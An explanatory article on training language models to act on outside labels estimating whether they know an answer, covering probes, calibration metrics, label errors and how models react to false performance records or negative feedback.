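# Training language models to act on outside labels about what they know

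## What does it mean to give a model a label about its own knowledge?

A large language model answers a question by continuing the text it is given, one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. It nearly always produces an answer, and its wrong answers read much like its right ones. One remedy is to have a separate system estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, to put that estimate in the model's input, and to train the model to act on it by answering plainly, answering with a caveat or declining. The estimate is a competence label, which is a statement in the input about whether the model will get a question right or how likely it is to do so.

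Few researchers have tested exactly this arrangement. Much of the relevant evidence comes from models that learned to use other labels, such as markers for the tone of a reply, or notes on source and quality at the start of training documents (metadata conditioning). Applying those results to labels about a model's own knowledge requires inference.

### A quiz assistant with one extra line

Suppose a user asks a quiz assistant which UK city was the first to be European City of Culture, in 1990. The answer is Glasgow. Before the model replies, a second program, called the predictor, adds a label to the input, either KNOWN or UNKNOWN. The label can also be a number, such as a 66% chance of answering correctly. The predictor might be a probe (a small classifier that uses the numbers the network computes internally while it processes text), another language model, or a simple statistical classifier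 that uses only the words of the question. The model that receives the label, and has been trained to act on it, is called the conditioned model. It can answer ("Glasgow"), hedge ("I'm not certain, but I think it was Glasgow") or abstain, which means declining to answer ("I don't know").

Models usually pick each token partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently on different tries. A label about what a model knows therefore needs a rule for how many right answers count as knowing. In *UAlign*, Xue, Mi and colleagues (2024) counted a question as known if at least one of ten sampled answers was right. Under that rule, a question can be correctly labeled "known" even though the model's next answer will probably be wrong.

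### One question in training, one in use

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Each example pairs an input with the reply the developers want, and the procedure adjusts the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) to make that reply more probable. With a competence label in the input, fine-tuning minimises

−log P(reply | question, label)

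over all the examples. The label stands to the right of the bar, next to the question, so the model can learn to write different replies to the same question depending on the line that comes with it.

Suppose the Glasgow question is in the training set. The developers have the correct answer, so they let the model try ten times and check its answers. The model gets two right, and the threshold is five, so the question receives the measured label UNKNOWN and the target reply becomes "I don't know". A question that the model gets right nine times receives KNOWN, with the correct answer as its target. The developers also use these checked questions to train the predictor, which learns to reproduce the label without seeing the correct answer.

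When the model is in use, the answer to a new question isn't known in advance, so the model receives a label based on the predictor's estimate. Measured labels are wrong only when there is a grading mistake, whereas predicted labels are wrong whenever the predictor is. Label reliability, the share of labels that are right, can therefore fall sharply between training and use, and a model trained only on measured labels will have seen almost no wrong ones during training.

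A label can be an ordinary word, such as KNOWN or UNKNOWN, or a control token, a short marker that a model learns from training examples to associate with a property of its output. The marker needs no meaning of its own. In *Reducing conversational agents' overconfidence through linguistic calibration*, Mielke, Szlam and colleagues (2020) used three control tokens to make a chatbot admit ignorance, express doubt or sound sure.

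### Calibration and the price of a mistake

If the predictor outputs probabilities, the first thing to check is calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Of all the questions with an estimate of 80%, the model should get about 80% right. The usual measure is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each bin by its size:

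ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |accuracy_b − confidence_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in bin b, and N is the total number of answers. An ECE of 0.5 means the stated numbers are off by fifty percentage points on average.

A predictor can have a low ECE without separating right answers from wrong ones. If the quiz assistant gets 30% of all questions right, a predictor that outputs 30% for every question has an ECE of zero. Researchers therefore also measure separation, usually with the AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random scores give an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1.

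Whether the assistant should act on a given probability depends on what a mistake costs. Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, used a simple scoring rule with a threshold τ between 0 and 1. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and an abstention scores zero. If the chance of being right is p, answering earns on average

p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

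so it pays to answer exactly when p is greater than τ. (The rule has no entry for hedging, although a hedged mistake presumably misleads people less than a confident one.)

Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) put the Glasgow question to Qwen3-14B, an open model with 14 billion parameters, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. The model answered York and gave its confidence as 85 out of 100. A probe on its internal state put the chance of a correct answer at about 66%. With τ at 0.75, the model would answer if it went by its own figure but abstain if it went by the probe's. With τ at 0.5, it would tell the user "York" in either case. Somebody has to choose such a threshold to turn the probe's figure into KNOWN or UNKNOWN, and that choice involves a judgement about how bad errors are.

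### Who acts on the estimate

Psychologists who study metacognition, the ability to assess and regulate one's own thinking, distinguish monitoring (judging how well one is doing) from control (acting on that judgement). *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026) applies this distinction to language models. The distinction helps separate three designs that are easy to confuse.

In the self-report design, the model monitors itself and states its confidence. Chuang, Sarma and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Route LLMs with Confidence Tokens*, let a model answer training questions, attached a "confident" marker to its right answers and an "unconfident" marker to its wrong ones, and fine-tuned it on the result. They blocked the training signal from the wrong answers themselves so that the model would not learn to repeat them. The fine-tuned model writes one of the two markers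 after each answer. If the probability of the "confident" marker is too low, the system passes the question to a larger model or treats the reply as a refusal. These markers look just like competence labels, but the model produces them as output instead of receiving them as input.

In the gate design, a program outside the model controls whether the user sees its answer. Terven and colleagues left Qwen3-14B unchanged and trained a separate scorer to judge each candidate answer. The system showed the answer if the scorer's probability exceeded a threshold, τ, and otherwise returned "I don't know". On trivia questions from TriviaQA, compared with a filter based on the original model's own assessment of its answers, the scorer raised coverage (the share of questions that get an answer) from 20.2% to 30.9% and lowered the share of wrong answers among those shown from 23.0% to 14.5%. On a second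 set of questions, the system still did worse than one that refuses everything. Terven and colleagues also trained the answering model itself to abstain and found no consistent gain, but that model was given only the threshold, not an estimate of its chance of being right, so the result is not evidence for or against competence labels.

In the label-as-input design discussed here, a predictor monitors what the model knows, and the model decides what to do with that information. Ding, Tomlin and Durrett (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Act*, put an estimate of the model's chance of answering correctly into the prompt and let the model choose between answering at once and accepting a penalty to search documents first. They used only prompting for this experiment; the model they trained received a different kind of label, estimates about file formats. Vinod, Ding and Stengel-Eskin (2026), in *CalVerT*,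 came closer to the full design by training two models that saw, before each action, a confidence score for the current answer and a score for how well the retrieved passages supported it. The prompt set no thresholds for these scores, which the paper describes as "inputs the agent reasons over rather than gates". Baan, Aziz and colleagues (2026), in *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?*, tested a related design without training, in which the model reads ten of its own sampled answers and then decides whether to answer, abstain or ask what the user meant.

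A model with the label in its input has more options than a gate, which can only open or close. It can also hedge, search or ask a question, and it can weigh the label against the rest of the input. But nothing forces it to use the label sensibly. In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, Moon (2026) gave twelve versions of small open models a threshold and the probability that a candidate answer was correct, then had them choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the models averaged 0.037. None of them had been trained for this task, and fine-tuning on labels has to provide that training.

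When a model refuses more often after being given a label, the cause may simply be that the new prompt mentions refusing. Moon's experiments showed a similar effect with a scoring rule instead of a competence label. Adding a line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain" raised the abstention rate from 20% to 91%. With that line present, raising the stated threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed the rate by less than one percentage point. A label-swap test guards against this misreading by changing only the label, keeping the question fixed, and measuring how much the output changes.

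### When the label is wrong

The model may or may not be able to answer the question, and the label may be right or wrong about this. If the model always does what the label suggests, there are four possible outcomes.

| | Label reads KNOWN | Label reads UNKNOWN |
|---|---|---|
| Model would answer correctly | Right label: a correct, plain answer | False UNKNOWN: a needless refusal or hedge |
| Model would answer wrongly | False KNOWN: a confident error | Right label: a justified refusal or hedge |

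Under the scoring rule above, a false KNOWN lowers the score by τ, because the assistant gives a wrong answer where it could have abstained. A false UNKNOWN lowers it by 1 − τ, the reward for the correct answer that the user never got. At τ = 0.5 the two errors are equally bad. At τ = 0.85, which might suit medical questions better than trivia, a false KNOWN is nearly six times as bad as a false UNKNOWN.

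This compares each outcome with the best available one. The results differ when the comparison is with the same model without a label. Baan and colleagues found that the six models they tested rarely abstained or asked for clarification by default. For such a model, a false KNOWN often changes little, since it would have given the wrong answer anyway, whereas a false UNKNOWN removes a correct answer that the user would otherwise have received. Over-reliance therefore refers only to following a wrong label in a case the model would have handled correctly without it. Under-reliance is ignoring a correct label that would have prevented a mistake, as when a quiz assistant answers "York" despite a correct UNKNOWN.

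Training can make a model rely far too heavily on a label, at least with another kind of label. In *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, Jia and Wu (2026) trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the correct option was always marked. When a wrong option was marked instead, the trained models chose it in 97–100% of cases.

### Why use an outside predictor

Giving a model an outside label can help because a separate predictor can often forecast the model's errors better than the model's own wording reveals them. Xi and colleagues compared one such predictor, a probe, with the stated confidence of two models on four sets of factual questions. On one set, where Qwen3-14B was right 27% of the time, its stated confidence had an ECE of 0.529 and the probe had an ECE of 0.014. The stated confidence was far too high but still ranked the answers fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.81 against 0.91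 for the probe. Across all eight combinations of model and question set, the probe's ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than that of the stated confidence. This probe reads the model's state after the model has finished reasoning and just before it writes the answer, so the model must work through the question once before a label exists.

Predictions about future events show a similar pattern. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), forecasts a model made with 93% confidence came true 70% of the time, and a probe cut the calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044. *Future Confidence Distillation in Large Language Models* (2026) found that probes outperformed stated confidence in all three domains.

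If a model's stated confidence is mostly too high, the predictor could be a simple correction curve. Ding and colleagues fitted a curve from stated confidence to observed accuracy, which reduced the ECE on a set of questions about obscure facts from 0.618 to 0.029. Xi and colleagues object that such corrections transfer poorly to other questions, because stated confidence reflects how ready the model is to commit to an answer more than how good its evidence is.

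An outsider can know a model's limits better than the model does, partly because problems that are hard for one model tend to be hard for others. Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models from the leading developers whether they could solve particular problems. After adjusting for overall ability, they found that differences in confidence between models predicted almost nothing about which would do better on a given problem. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) found that models predicting their own correctness had no consistent advantage over models predicting another's. For models that also take images, *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?* (2026) found that the average accuracy of other models identified the harder of two unfamiliar kinds of task in 94–96% of cases, while models trained to predict their own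 accuracy did so in 48–68%.

Some alternative signals work no better than the model's own behaviour. Moon had models indicate in advance whether they knew each answer, read the estimate from their output probabilities, and declined the questions with the lowest estimates. This worked no better than letting the models choose which questions to decline.

One could also use the predictor only during training, to teach the model to state the predictor's number itself. Xi and colleagues did this because many commercial services return only text, not the internal state a probe needs. On the three question sets not used in training, the ECE of Qwen3-14B's stated confidence fell from 0.542 to 0.113. The probe's average on those sets was about 0.056, so roughly half of the remaining error arose when the model had to state the number itself.

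## Where do the labels come from, and how accurate are they?

The simplest measured label is the share of a model's sampled answers that are right. For K answers to one question, the confidence score is

c = (number correct) / K

Suppose the quiz assistant tries the City of Culture question ten times and writes "York" five times, "Glasgow" twice, "Liverpool" twice and "Edinburgh" once. Two answers out of ten are right, so c = 0.2.

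Semantic entropy uses the same ten answers but measures how much they disagree in meaning:

e = −Σ p(s) log p(s)

The sum runs over groups of answers with the same meaning ("Glasgow" and "It was Glasgow" form one group), and p(s) is the share of answers in group s. The shares here are 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1. With natural logarithms,

e = 0.5 × 0.693 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.2 × 1.609 + 0.1 × 2.303 ≈ 1.22

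If all ten answers agreed, e would be 0, and if all ten differed it would be 2.30.

A system can compute semantic entropy, e, without knowing the correct answer, so it can do this for any question a user asks. The confidence score requires an answer key, so it can't be used after deployment. But semantic entropy misses consistent mistakes. If the assistant wrote "York" all ten times, e would be 0, the same as if it had written "Glasgow" ten times. Xue and colleagues use both measures as labels in UAlign.

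### Measured labels contain errors too

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how often a model answers a question correctly. If the threshold for KNOWN is five correct answers out of ten, a question the model has a 40% chance of answering correctly will still be labeled KNOWN about 37% of the time. More samples make the estimate more precise but take more compute. In *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) drew 50 answers per question from small models but only five from the larger GPT-OSS-20B.

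The rule for labeling a question "unknown" also affects what a predictor learns. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) counted a question as unknown if none of six answers was right. The three models declined to answer most questions, so abstentions made up 68–92% of the unknown group. A predictor trained on these labels mostly learns when the model will decline rather than when it will be wrong.

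Labels are least reliable for questions the model partly knows. An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, point to lucky guesses and to right answers marked wrong because of their format. One existing filter keeps only questions where all ten sampled answers are right or all ten are wrong. An and colleagues instead train a probe and keep the quarter of questions on which it is most certain. Both methods make the labels more reliable, but they remove borderline questions from the training set, even though users will still ask them.

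Grading errors also make labels inaccurate. *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (Cacioli, 2026) compared an automatic grader with 1,200 human judgements. The grader rejected 53% of one model's correct answers and 26% of another's, because it failed to recognise a right answer inside a longer sentence. A corrected grader agreed better with people (0.86 instead of 0.76), but about 18% of the answers it rejected were correct. A predictor trained on such grades would underestimate what a wordy model knows.

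### What each method needs

The other methods need an answer key only during training, or not at all.

| Method | Needs the correct answer | Needs the model to answer first, in use |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence score | For every question it labels | Yes, several times |
| Semantic entropy | Never | Yes, several times |
| Classifier on the question's text | In training only | No |
| Probe on internal activations | In training only | Only some probes |
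| The model's internal probability of "yes, I can answer" | Never | No |
| Another model's estimate | Usually in training only | No, but it helps |

Most of the accuracy figures for these methods are AUROCs. Suppose a predictor scores five questions. The model gets three right, with scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two wrong, with scores of 0.6 and 0.2. That makes six pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The AUROC is the fraction of these pairs in which the right answer has the higher score, which is 5/6, or about 0.83 (the exception is 0.4 against 0.6). Halving every score would leave it unchanged, because only the order counts. *Fine-Tuning Language Models to Know What They Know* (Park, Meyerson and colleagues, 2026) treats values from 0.5 to 0.7 as low to marginal and values above 0.7 as moderate to high.

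Cacioli's results show what such values mean in practice. The confidence signal was the average log-probability that a model gave to the tokens of its answer, so it was available only after the answer was written. For the base version of Llama-3-8B, the signal had an AUROC of 0.85 on trivia, and keeping only the more confident half of the answers raised accuracy from 48% to 74%. For Gemma-2-9B, the AUROC was 0.76, and the same filtering raised accuracy from 63% to 80%.

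### Predicting success before the model answers

Kadavath, Conerly, Askell and colleagues pioneered this work in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022). They trained models to predict, without seeing any proposed answer, whether they knew the answer to a question. They called this prediction P(IK), for "I know". Their models were proprietary and are now old, but later researchers have tried similar methods on open models.

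Cencerrado, Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, compared a question-only classifier with a probe on six open models of 7 to 70 billion parameters. The classifier received a list of 3,072 numbers that represented the question's text and had no access to the model. The probe used the model's activations (its internal numbers) at the end of the question. To build it, the researchers averaged the activations for questions the model got right (μ_right) and for those it got wrong (μ_wrong), and took the difference:

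w = μ_right − μ_wrong

A new question with activations h then gets the score (h − μ)·w / ‖w‖, where μ is the midpoint between the two averages. The score is high if h lies towards the "right" side. About 160 questions were enough for a fairly robust probe.

Both predictors were trained on TriviaQA and tested on five kinds of question that were not in the training data. The table gives the AUROC averaged over the six models, with the confidence the models stated in words for comparison.

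| Questions | Classifier on text | Probe | Stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA (familiar) | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.57 |
| Birth years of notable people | 0.66 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| Countries of cities | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.63 |
| Simple arithmetic | 0.44 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| Olympic gold medals | 0.61 | 0.66 | 0.55 |
| Mathematical word problems | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.54 |

The text classifier did slightly better than the probe on familiar trivia, although it had no access to the model's internal state, but it did much worse on unfamiliar facts. None of the methods worked on the word problems. Stated confidence did poorly on average, with one exception on simple arithmetic, where the 70-billion-parameter model's stated confidence scored 0.91, against 0.84 for the probe.

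Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025), in *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, explain how a predictor can do well on familiar questions while learning little about the model. If a model is good at science and bad at history, the predictor can score well by recognising the topic. It can also learn that questions with two options are easier to guess. Incomplete answer keys create another shortcut. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, other correct answers count as errors, and the predictor learns to expect errors on that type of question. Seo and colleagues therefore estimate how well the question alone predicts success and subtract this from the predictor's total performance. They use the remainder to measure how much the predictor has learned about the model itself.

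Probes can take the same shortcuts, and they don't always transfer as well as in Cencerrado and colleagues' experiment. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) tested how well probes transferred between three sets of questions, measuring their margin over always guessing the more common outcome. For a Llama model, the margin shrank only from 18.9 to 15.2 percentage points. A Qwen model's probe had only a small margin on the original questions. A Gemma model's probe did better than Qwen's on those questions, but when transferred it was on average worse than the guess. So a probe that works on one model's trivia answers needs to be tested again for each new model and each new kind of question.

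A simple probe may be the safer choice for unfamiliar topics, though the best evidence is for a different label, which marks whether a passage contains the answer to a question. *You Only Pass Once* (Luo, He and colleagues, 2026) compared a difference of averages, like the one above, with fine-tuning the model to make the judgement itself. Fine-tuning was more accurate on familiar data, with 91% of judgements correct against 83%. On new datasets, its accuracy fell to 69%, while the difference of averages was still 80% accurate. The comparison slightly favours the simple method, because that method's cut-off relied on exactly half of the test questions being answerable.

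### Reasoning makes early prediction harder

Lugoloobi and colleagues trained separate probes for mathematics and programming, again on activations from before the answer. The mathematics probes beat a baseline that used only the words in the problem. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, for example, the probe's AUROC was 0.84 and the baseline's was 0.64. The gap was smaller on programming problems. Probes on these activations also predicted how hard people find a problem better than how often the model solves it, with rank correlations of 0.83–0.87 and 0.40–0.64 respectively.

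Prediction got worse as the model reasoned for longer. When GPT-OSS-20B moved from low to high reasoning effort, its accuracy on mathematics rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. A more flexible probe recovered most of the loss for this yes-or-no label, though not when it had to predict the success rate over several samples. This matters because current models often reason at length before they answer. Xi and colleagues' probe avoids the problem because it runs after the reasoning. (Mielke and colleagues also chose their chatbot's control token with a classifier that drew on its internal states.)

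A system can also skip training altogether. Chen, de Melo and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models*, ask the model whether it can answer a question accurately, yes or no, and read off the probability of "yes" without letting it write anything. They do this at every layer l of the network and every token n of the prompt, and take a weighted average:

IC = Σ_n Σ_l w(n, l) · P(yes | h(n, l))

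The weights are largest at the last token and the last layer. On grade-school mathematics with Qwen2.5-14B, the method took 0.3 seconds per question and reached an AUROC of 0.67, compared with 152 seconds and 0.60 for semantic entropy. Its average AUROC over trivia, science and mathematics ranged from 0.60 for the smallest of three models to 0.67 for the largest, with calibration errors (ECE) of 0.13–0.17. The method is fast and takes little compute, but labels with AUROCs this low will often be wrong.

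### Estimates from another model

If the predictor is a different model, it has no access to the first model's internal state, but this reduces its accuracy very little. In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) predicted whether a model would answer correctly, using either its own activations or those of another model given the same question. Across full test sets, the model's own activations gave no reliable advantage, largely because the two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of factual questions and 75% of mathematical ones. On questions where the two models differed, the model's own activations didn't help in mathematics. They did help on factual questions, but closed only about 5% of the gap between the best outside predictor and a perfect score.

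*Generalized Correctness Models* reports a similar result for models that read only the question. Llama3-70B, fine-tuned to predict its own success on the exam questions of MMLU, was right 77.6% of the time, and Qwen2.5-72B was right 78.2% of the time. But Llama3-70B answers 78.3% of MMLU questions correctly, so a predictor that always outputs "right" would be about as accurate.

Predictors do better when they can also read the answer. One such predictor, an 8-billion-parameter model trained on eight models' MMLU results, separated right from wrong answers on TriviaQA as well as a predictor trained on TriviaQA itself, with an AUROC of 0.90 for both. But its probabilities were less well calibrated, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.105 compared with 0.023. Recalibrating it with 5% of the TriviaQA data reduced the ECE to 0.031, so a small set of checked questions from a new area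 may be enough to correct labels that give a percentage.

Sometimes no correct answers are available for calibration. In *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) instead use a base model, one that developers have not yet fine-tuned into an assistant, because its confidence is usually better calibrated. They soften the assistant's probabilities to match the base model's. They use only questions on which both models choose the same answer, since otherwise the base model's confidence refers to a different answer. With a base version of Gemma-3-12B as the reference, this method reduced GPT-4o's expected calibration error (ECE) on medical exam questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

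Researchers can also move a trained probe from one model to another. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), a probe trained on one model's partial math solutions predicted whether a second model's solutions would be correct. Its AUROC after recalibration was 0.78, which was 3.8 percentage points below that of a probe trained on the second model itself.

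### Accuracy by subject, and in rare groups

An average over all questions can hide large differences between subjects. Cacioli measured how much knowing a model's token probabilities reduces uncertainty about whether its answer is right, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely). The value was lowest in science and technology for all four models. For Gemma-2-9B, it was 0.08 in that category, compared with 0.14 in history and politics and 0.28 in pop culture and entertainment. A label based on this signal would therefore help least in science, where users may need it more than in pop culture.

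A well-calibrated predictor can still produce labels that are mostly wrong on a particular topic. Suppose it estimates an 80% chance that the model will answer each of 1,000 questions correctly, and the model gets 800 right. The predictor is then perfectly calibrated on these questions. But suppose 50 of them are about a rare disease, and the model gets only 10 of those right. With a threshold of 50%, all 1,000 questions receive the label KNOWN, which is wrong for 40 of the 50 questions about the disease even though it is right for 80% of questions overall.

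Labels can be accurate overall even when most of the UNKNOWN ones are wrong. Park and colleagues' results show this pattern in Gemini 3 Flash's own statements about whether it knew the answers to trivia questions. It said it knew 96% of the answers, and its statements matched its results 91% of the time. But when asked directly, it correctly answered 77% of the few questions it had said it did not know. The same figure was 82% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 54% for GPT 5.2. If a system turned these statements into labels, most of its UNKNOWN labels would be wrong, and a model that obeyed them would be able to answer most of the questions it refused.

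The obvious remedy is to check and correct the predictor separately for each group. Luo, Wang and colleagues do this for each of the 57 subjects in MMLU. It works only if somebody has thought of the group beforehand and has enough questions from it. Ten questions about the rare disease would be too few, because a model that is right 20% of the time would still get four or more right in about one test out of eight. Results from other models may help find such groups, since they can be used to forecast a model's weak areas.

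## What do models do with such claims before any special training?

People already tell language models how competent the models are. A system prompt may begin "You are an expert in biology", and a user may object that the last answer was wrong. Models react to such statements even without fine-tuning to use competence labels, and any later training has to build on or undo these reactions.

A model could treat such a statement as evidence. If the quiz assistant were told that it would probably miss the City of Culture question, it would become less confident in "York", especially if the source of the warning is usually right. Or the model could treat the statement as an instruction, and hedge or switch to another city because it reads the prompt as a request to do so. The two reactions can look the same when the statement is true, but they differ more when it is false or the model has good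 reason to doubt it.

None of the experiments below gave a model a predictor's label and let it abstain. The closest one used records of a model's past answers. The others used feedback on a finished answer, false claims about a problem, or descriptions of a role.

### Forecasts from true and false records

Kim and Moon, in *Do Vision-Language Models Know Their Own Visual Weaknesses?*, tested 33 models that take images as well as text, 27 open and six proprietary. Before a model answered any questions, they described a kind of task to it, such as counting objects, and showed it two example questions. They then asked the model what percentage of 100 new questions of that kind it would get right.

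Without further information, the models' forecasts were poor. The open models forecast an average accuracy of 84% and scored 72%. Two of the strongest proprietary models, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Sonnet 5.5, gave forecasts that were 12 and 18 percentage points too low. When Kim and Moon compared kinds of task in pairs, the open models' forecasts were lower for the harder kind in 52% of cases, barely better than chance. Picking the kind on which the other open models had the lower average accuracy was right in 94%. GLM-4.6V-Flash, for example, forecast about 80% for questions on spatial relations and 82% for mathematics with figures, but scored 88% and 52%.

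The result depended somewhat on the prompt's wording. Other example questions raised it from 52% to between 58% and 68%, while asking for a direct choice between two kinds lowered it to 42%. The models identified their own harder kind more often (59%) when asked about "a typical vision-language model" than when asked about themselves. They seem to have some knowledge of which tasks are hard in general that they don't apply to themselves.

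Kim and Moon then added a record of up to 15 questions of the same kind that the model had answered earlier, with each answer marked right or wrong. With 15 questions, the average error of the open models' forecasts fell from 22 to 12 points. The same answers without the marks reduced it only to 19. A single line with the number of right answers worked about as well as the full record. That line is close to a competence label, but it gives the model a measured success rate for a kind of task, not for a single question. The models didn't just repeat this rate, and when their forecasts differed from it, they were higher 89% of the time.

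In the most telling test, the researchers showed each model another model's record and presented it as the model's own. All 26 open models in this analysis moved their forecasts towards the false record, by an average of 5.4 points for every 10 points of difference between the two records. If a model's real record showed 40% and the false one showed 80%, its forecast would rise by about 22 points. The prompt didn't tell the models to adopt the record, and they moved only part of the way, so this looks more like weighing evidence than obeying. But a model with a good sense of its own abilities should have moved less. These models had little such knowledge to weigh against the false record, and a model without special training may be in the same position when given a false competence label. The experiment measured only forecasts, so it remains unclear whether a model would also answer fewer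 questions after reading a bad record.

Kim and Moon also fine-tuned three of the models to forecast their own accuracy, then tested them on types of task left out of training. The models learned their general level of accuracy, and their forecasts went from 13–16 points too high to within about two points of the truth. Models trained on another model's accuracy learned that model's level instead. Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-31B, trained on the results of the weaker GLM-4.6V-Flash, underestimated their own accuracy by 7.5 and 9.1 points.

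The training did not reliably teach the models more about which kinds of task were hard for them in particular than another model's results did. It still helped with choosing which kinds of task to hand to a stronger system. On a scale where 0 is a random order and 1 is the ideal order, the three models improved from 0.10 to 0.59. Training on another model's accuracy gave 0.49, and ranking them by the other models' average accuracy, with no forecast, gave about 0.84.

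### Telling a model that its answer is wrong

Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained a small model to predict the main product of a chemical reaction. They started from Qwen3-8B, which got 1.2% of the products right, and trained it in three stages:

1. A larger model, Kimi K3, wrote explanations of 40,000 reactions with the correct product in view, and the researchers fine-tuned the small model on the explanations and products. Accuracy rose to 31.0%.
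2. The small model tried every training reaction eight times, and the researchers fine-tuned it on its own correct solutions. Accuracy rose to 38.9%.
3. The researchers paired a correct solution with an incorrect one for the same reaction and trained the model to prefer the correct one, a method called direct preference optimization. Accuracy rose to 42.8%.

None of this training included feedback on a finished answer, so the model had not learned any particular way to respond to such feedback. After each stage, the researchers had the model answer 5,000 test reactions and followed each answer with a second message that did not depend on whether the answer was right. The table gives the share of right answers that the model changed to wrong ones and the share of wrong answers that it corrected.

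| Second message | Right answers dropped, stage 1 | Right answers dropped, stage 3 | Wrong answers repaired, stage 1 | Wrong answers repaired, stage 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer is correct | 2.5% | 2.6% | 0.9% | 1.7% |
| Neutral request to review | 5.7% | 3.6% | 1.3% | 1.8% |
| There may be an issue | 10.6% | 11.7% | 2.8% | 3.9% |
| An evaluator marked it wrong | 26.6% | 30.1% | 5.2% | 5.8% |
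| Answer is incorrect | 31.0% | 32.3% | 6.3% | 6.4% |
| None (a fresh attempt instead) | 41.8% | 25.1% | 17.2% | 17.4% |

When told that its answer was incorrect, the model abandoned 22–32% of its right answers, depending on the stage (22% at stage 2), and corrected about 6% of its wrong ones. Aneesh and colleagues conclude that it treats negative feedback as an instruction to change the answer rather than as evidence.

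The wording of the messages makes this hard to establish. The "incorrect" message also told the model to find the mistake and give the correct product, and the evaluator message told it to revise the answer, so a model that kept its answer would have been disobeying. The milder message only asked for a double-check, and the model then dropped 8–12% of its right answers, compared with 3–6% after the neutral request. So doubt has some effect without an order to change anything, but the experiment can't show how much of the larger effect of the other two messages comes from the order and how much from the stronger claim. The model gave up slightly fewer right answers after the evaluator's verdict than after the unexplained assertion, even though the verdict ought to be better evidence, which favours the view that it was following instructions.

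Aneesh and colleagues also argue that an ideal model would ignore the feedback, because it contains no information about the reaction. This seems too strict, since the model couldn't know that every answer received the same message, and people who call an answer wrong often have a reason. The stronger criticism is that the model made poor use of the message even when it was true. After stage 3, 58.4% of first answers were wrong. If the "incorrect" message had gone only to those answers, accuracy would have risen by 3.7 points, at the repair rate in the table. Discarding those answers and letting the model try again without any message would have added about 10 points.

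The table also shows how reliable such feedback must be to do more good than harm. Let q be the share of "incorrect" messages that are true. If the stage 3 rates apply to whichever answers receive the message, accuracy improves only when

6.4q > 32.3(1 − q)

which means that q must exceed about 0.83. This model had to give an answer, though. The quiz assistant could abstain, so a correct UNKNOWN could help it even if it never found "Glasgow".

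After stage 1, accuracy was 3.7 points lower when the model was told "incorrect" than when it received the neutral request. After stage 3, the gap was 9.2 points. The model gave up almost the same share of its right answers at both stages, so much of the growth comes from its having more right answers to lose and fewer wrong ones to fix. The comparison with fresh attempts is more worrying. After stage 1, the model lost more right answers by trying again than by being told it was wrong. After stage 3, its answers varied less between attempts, but it gave up 32.3% of the right ones when told they were wrong, more than it lost by trying again. These results come from one small model, trained once.

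### Keeping a wrong answer despite correct feedback

Much larger models can fail in the opposite way. *Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gave five models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 4 Maverick, up to ten attempts at each problem. The models received feedback after every wrong attempt but never after a right one, so the verdict was always true. The simplest feedback was "The answer is wrong!", and the most detailed was an explanation by GPT-4.1 mini, which had access to the correct answer. A filter masked that answer if it appeared in the explanation.

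Accuracy rose quickly for two to four rounds and then more slowly, and it stayed below the level the models would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15–25% short of that level on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. On TriviaQA, about 72% of the errors Claude 3.7 still made after ten rounds came from failing to use clear and accurate feedback. Across four sets of questions, with and without extended thinking, the share ranged from 63% to 100%. Another model, o4-mini, classified these errors, and human annotators agreed with it on 96% of a sample.

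On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two options that the feedback had already ruled out. This fits neither reading well, since a model that either obeyed the feedback or treated it as evidence would choose something else. If models were weighing the feedback against their own belief, one would expect them to resist more when they had been more confident in their first answer, but Jiang and colleagues found no such relationship. It helped to draw 25 answers at a time and discard those that had already failed, rather than rely on the model to avoid them, but accuracy still fell short of the target.

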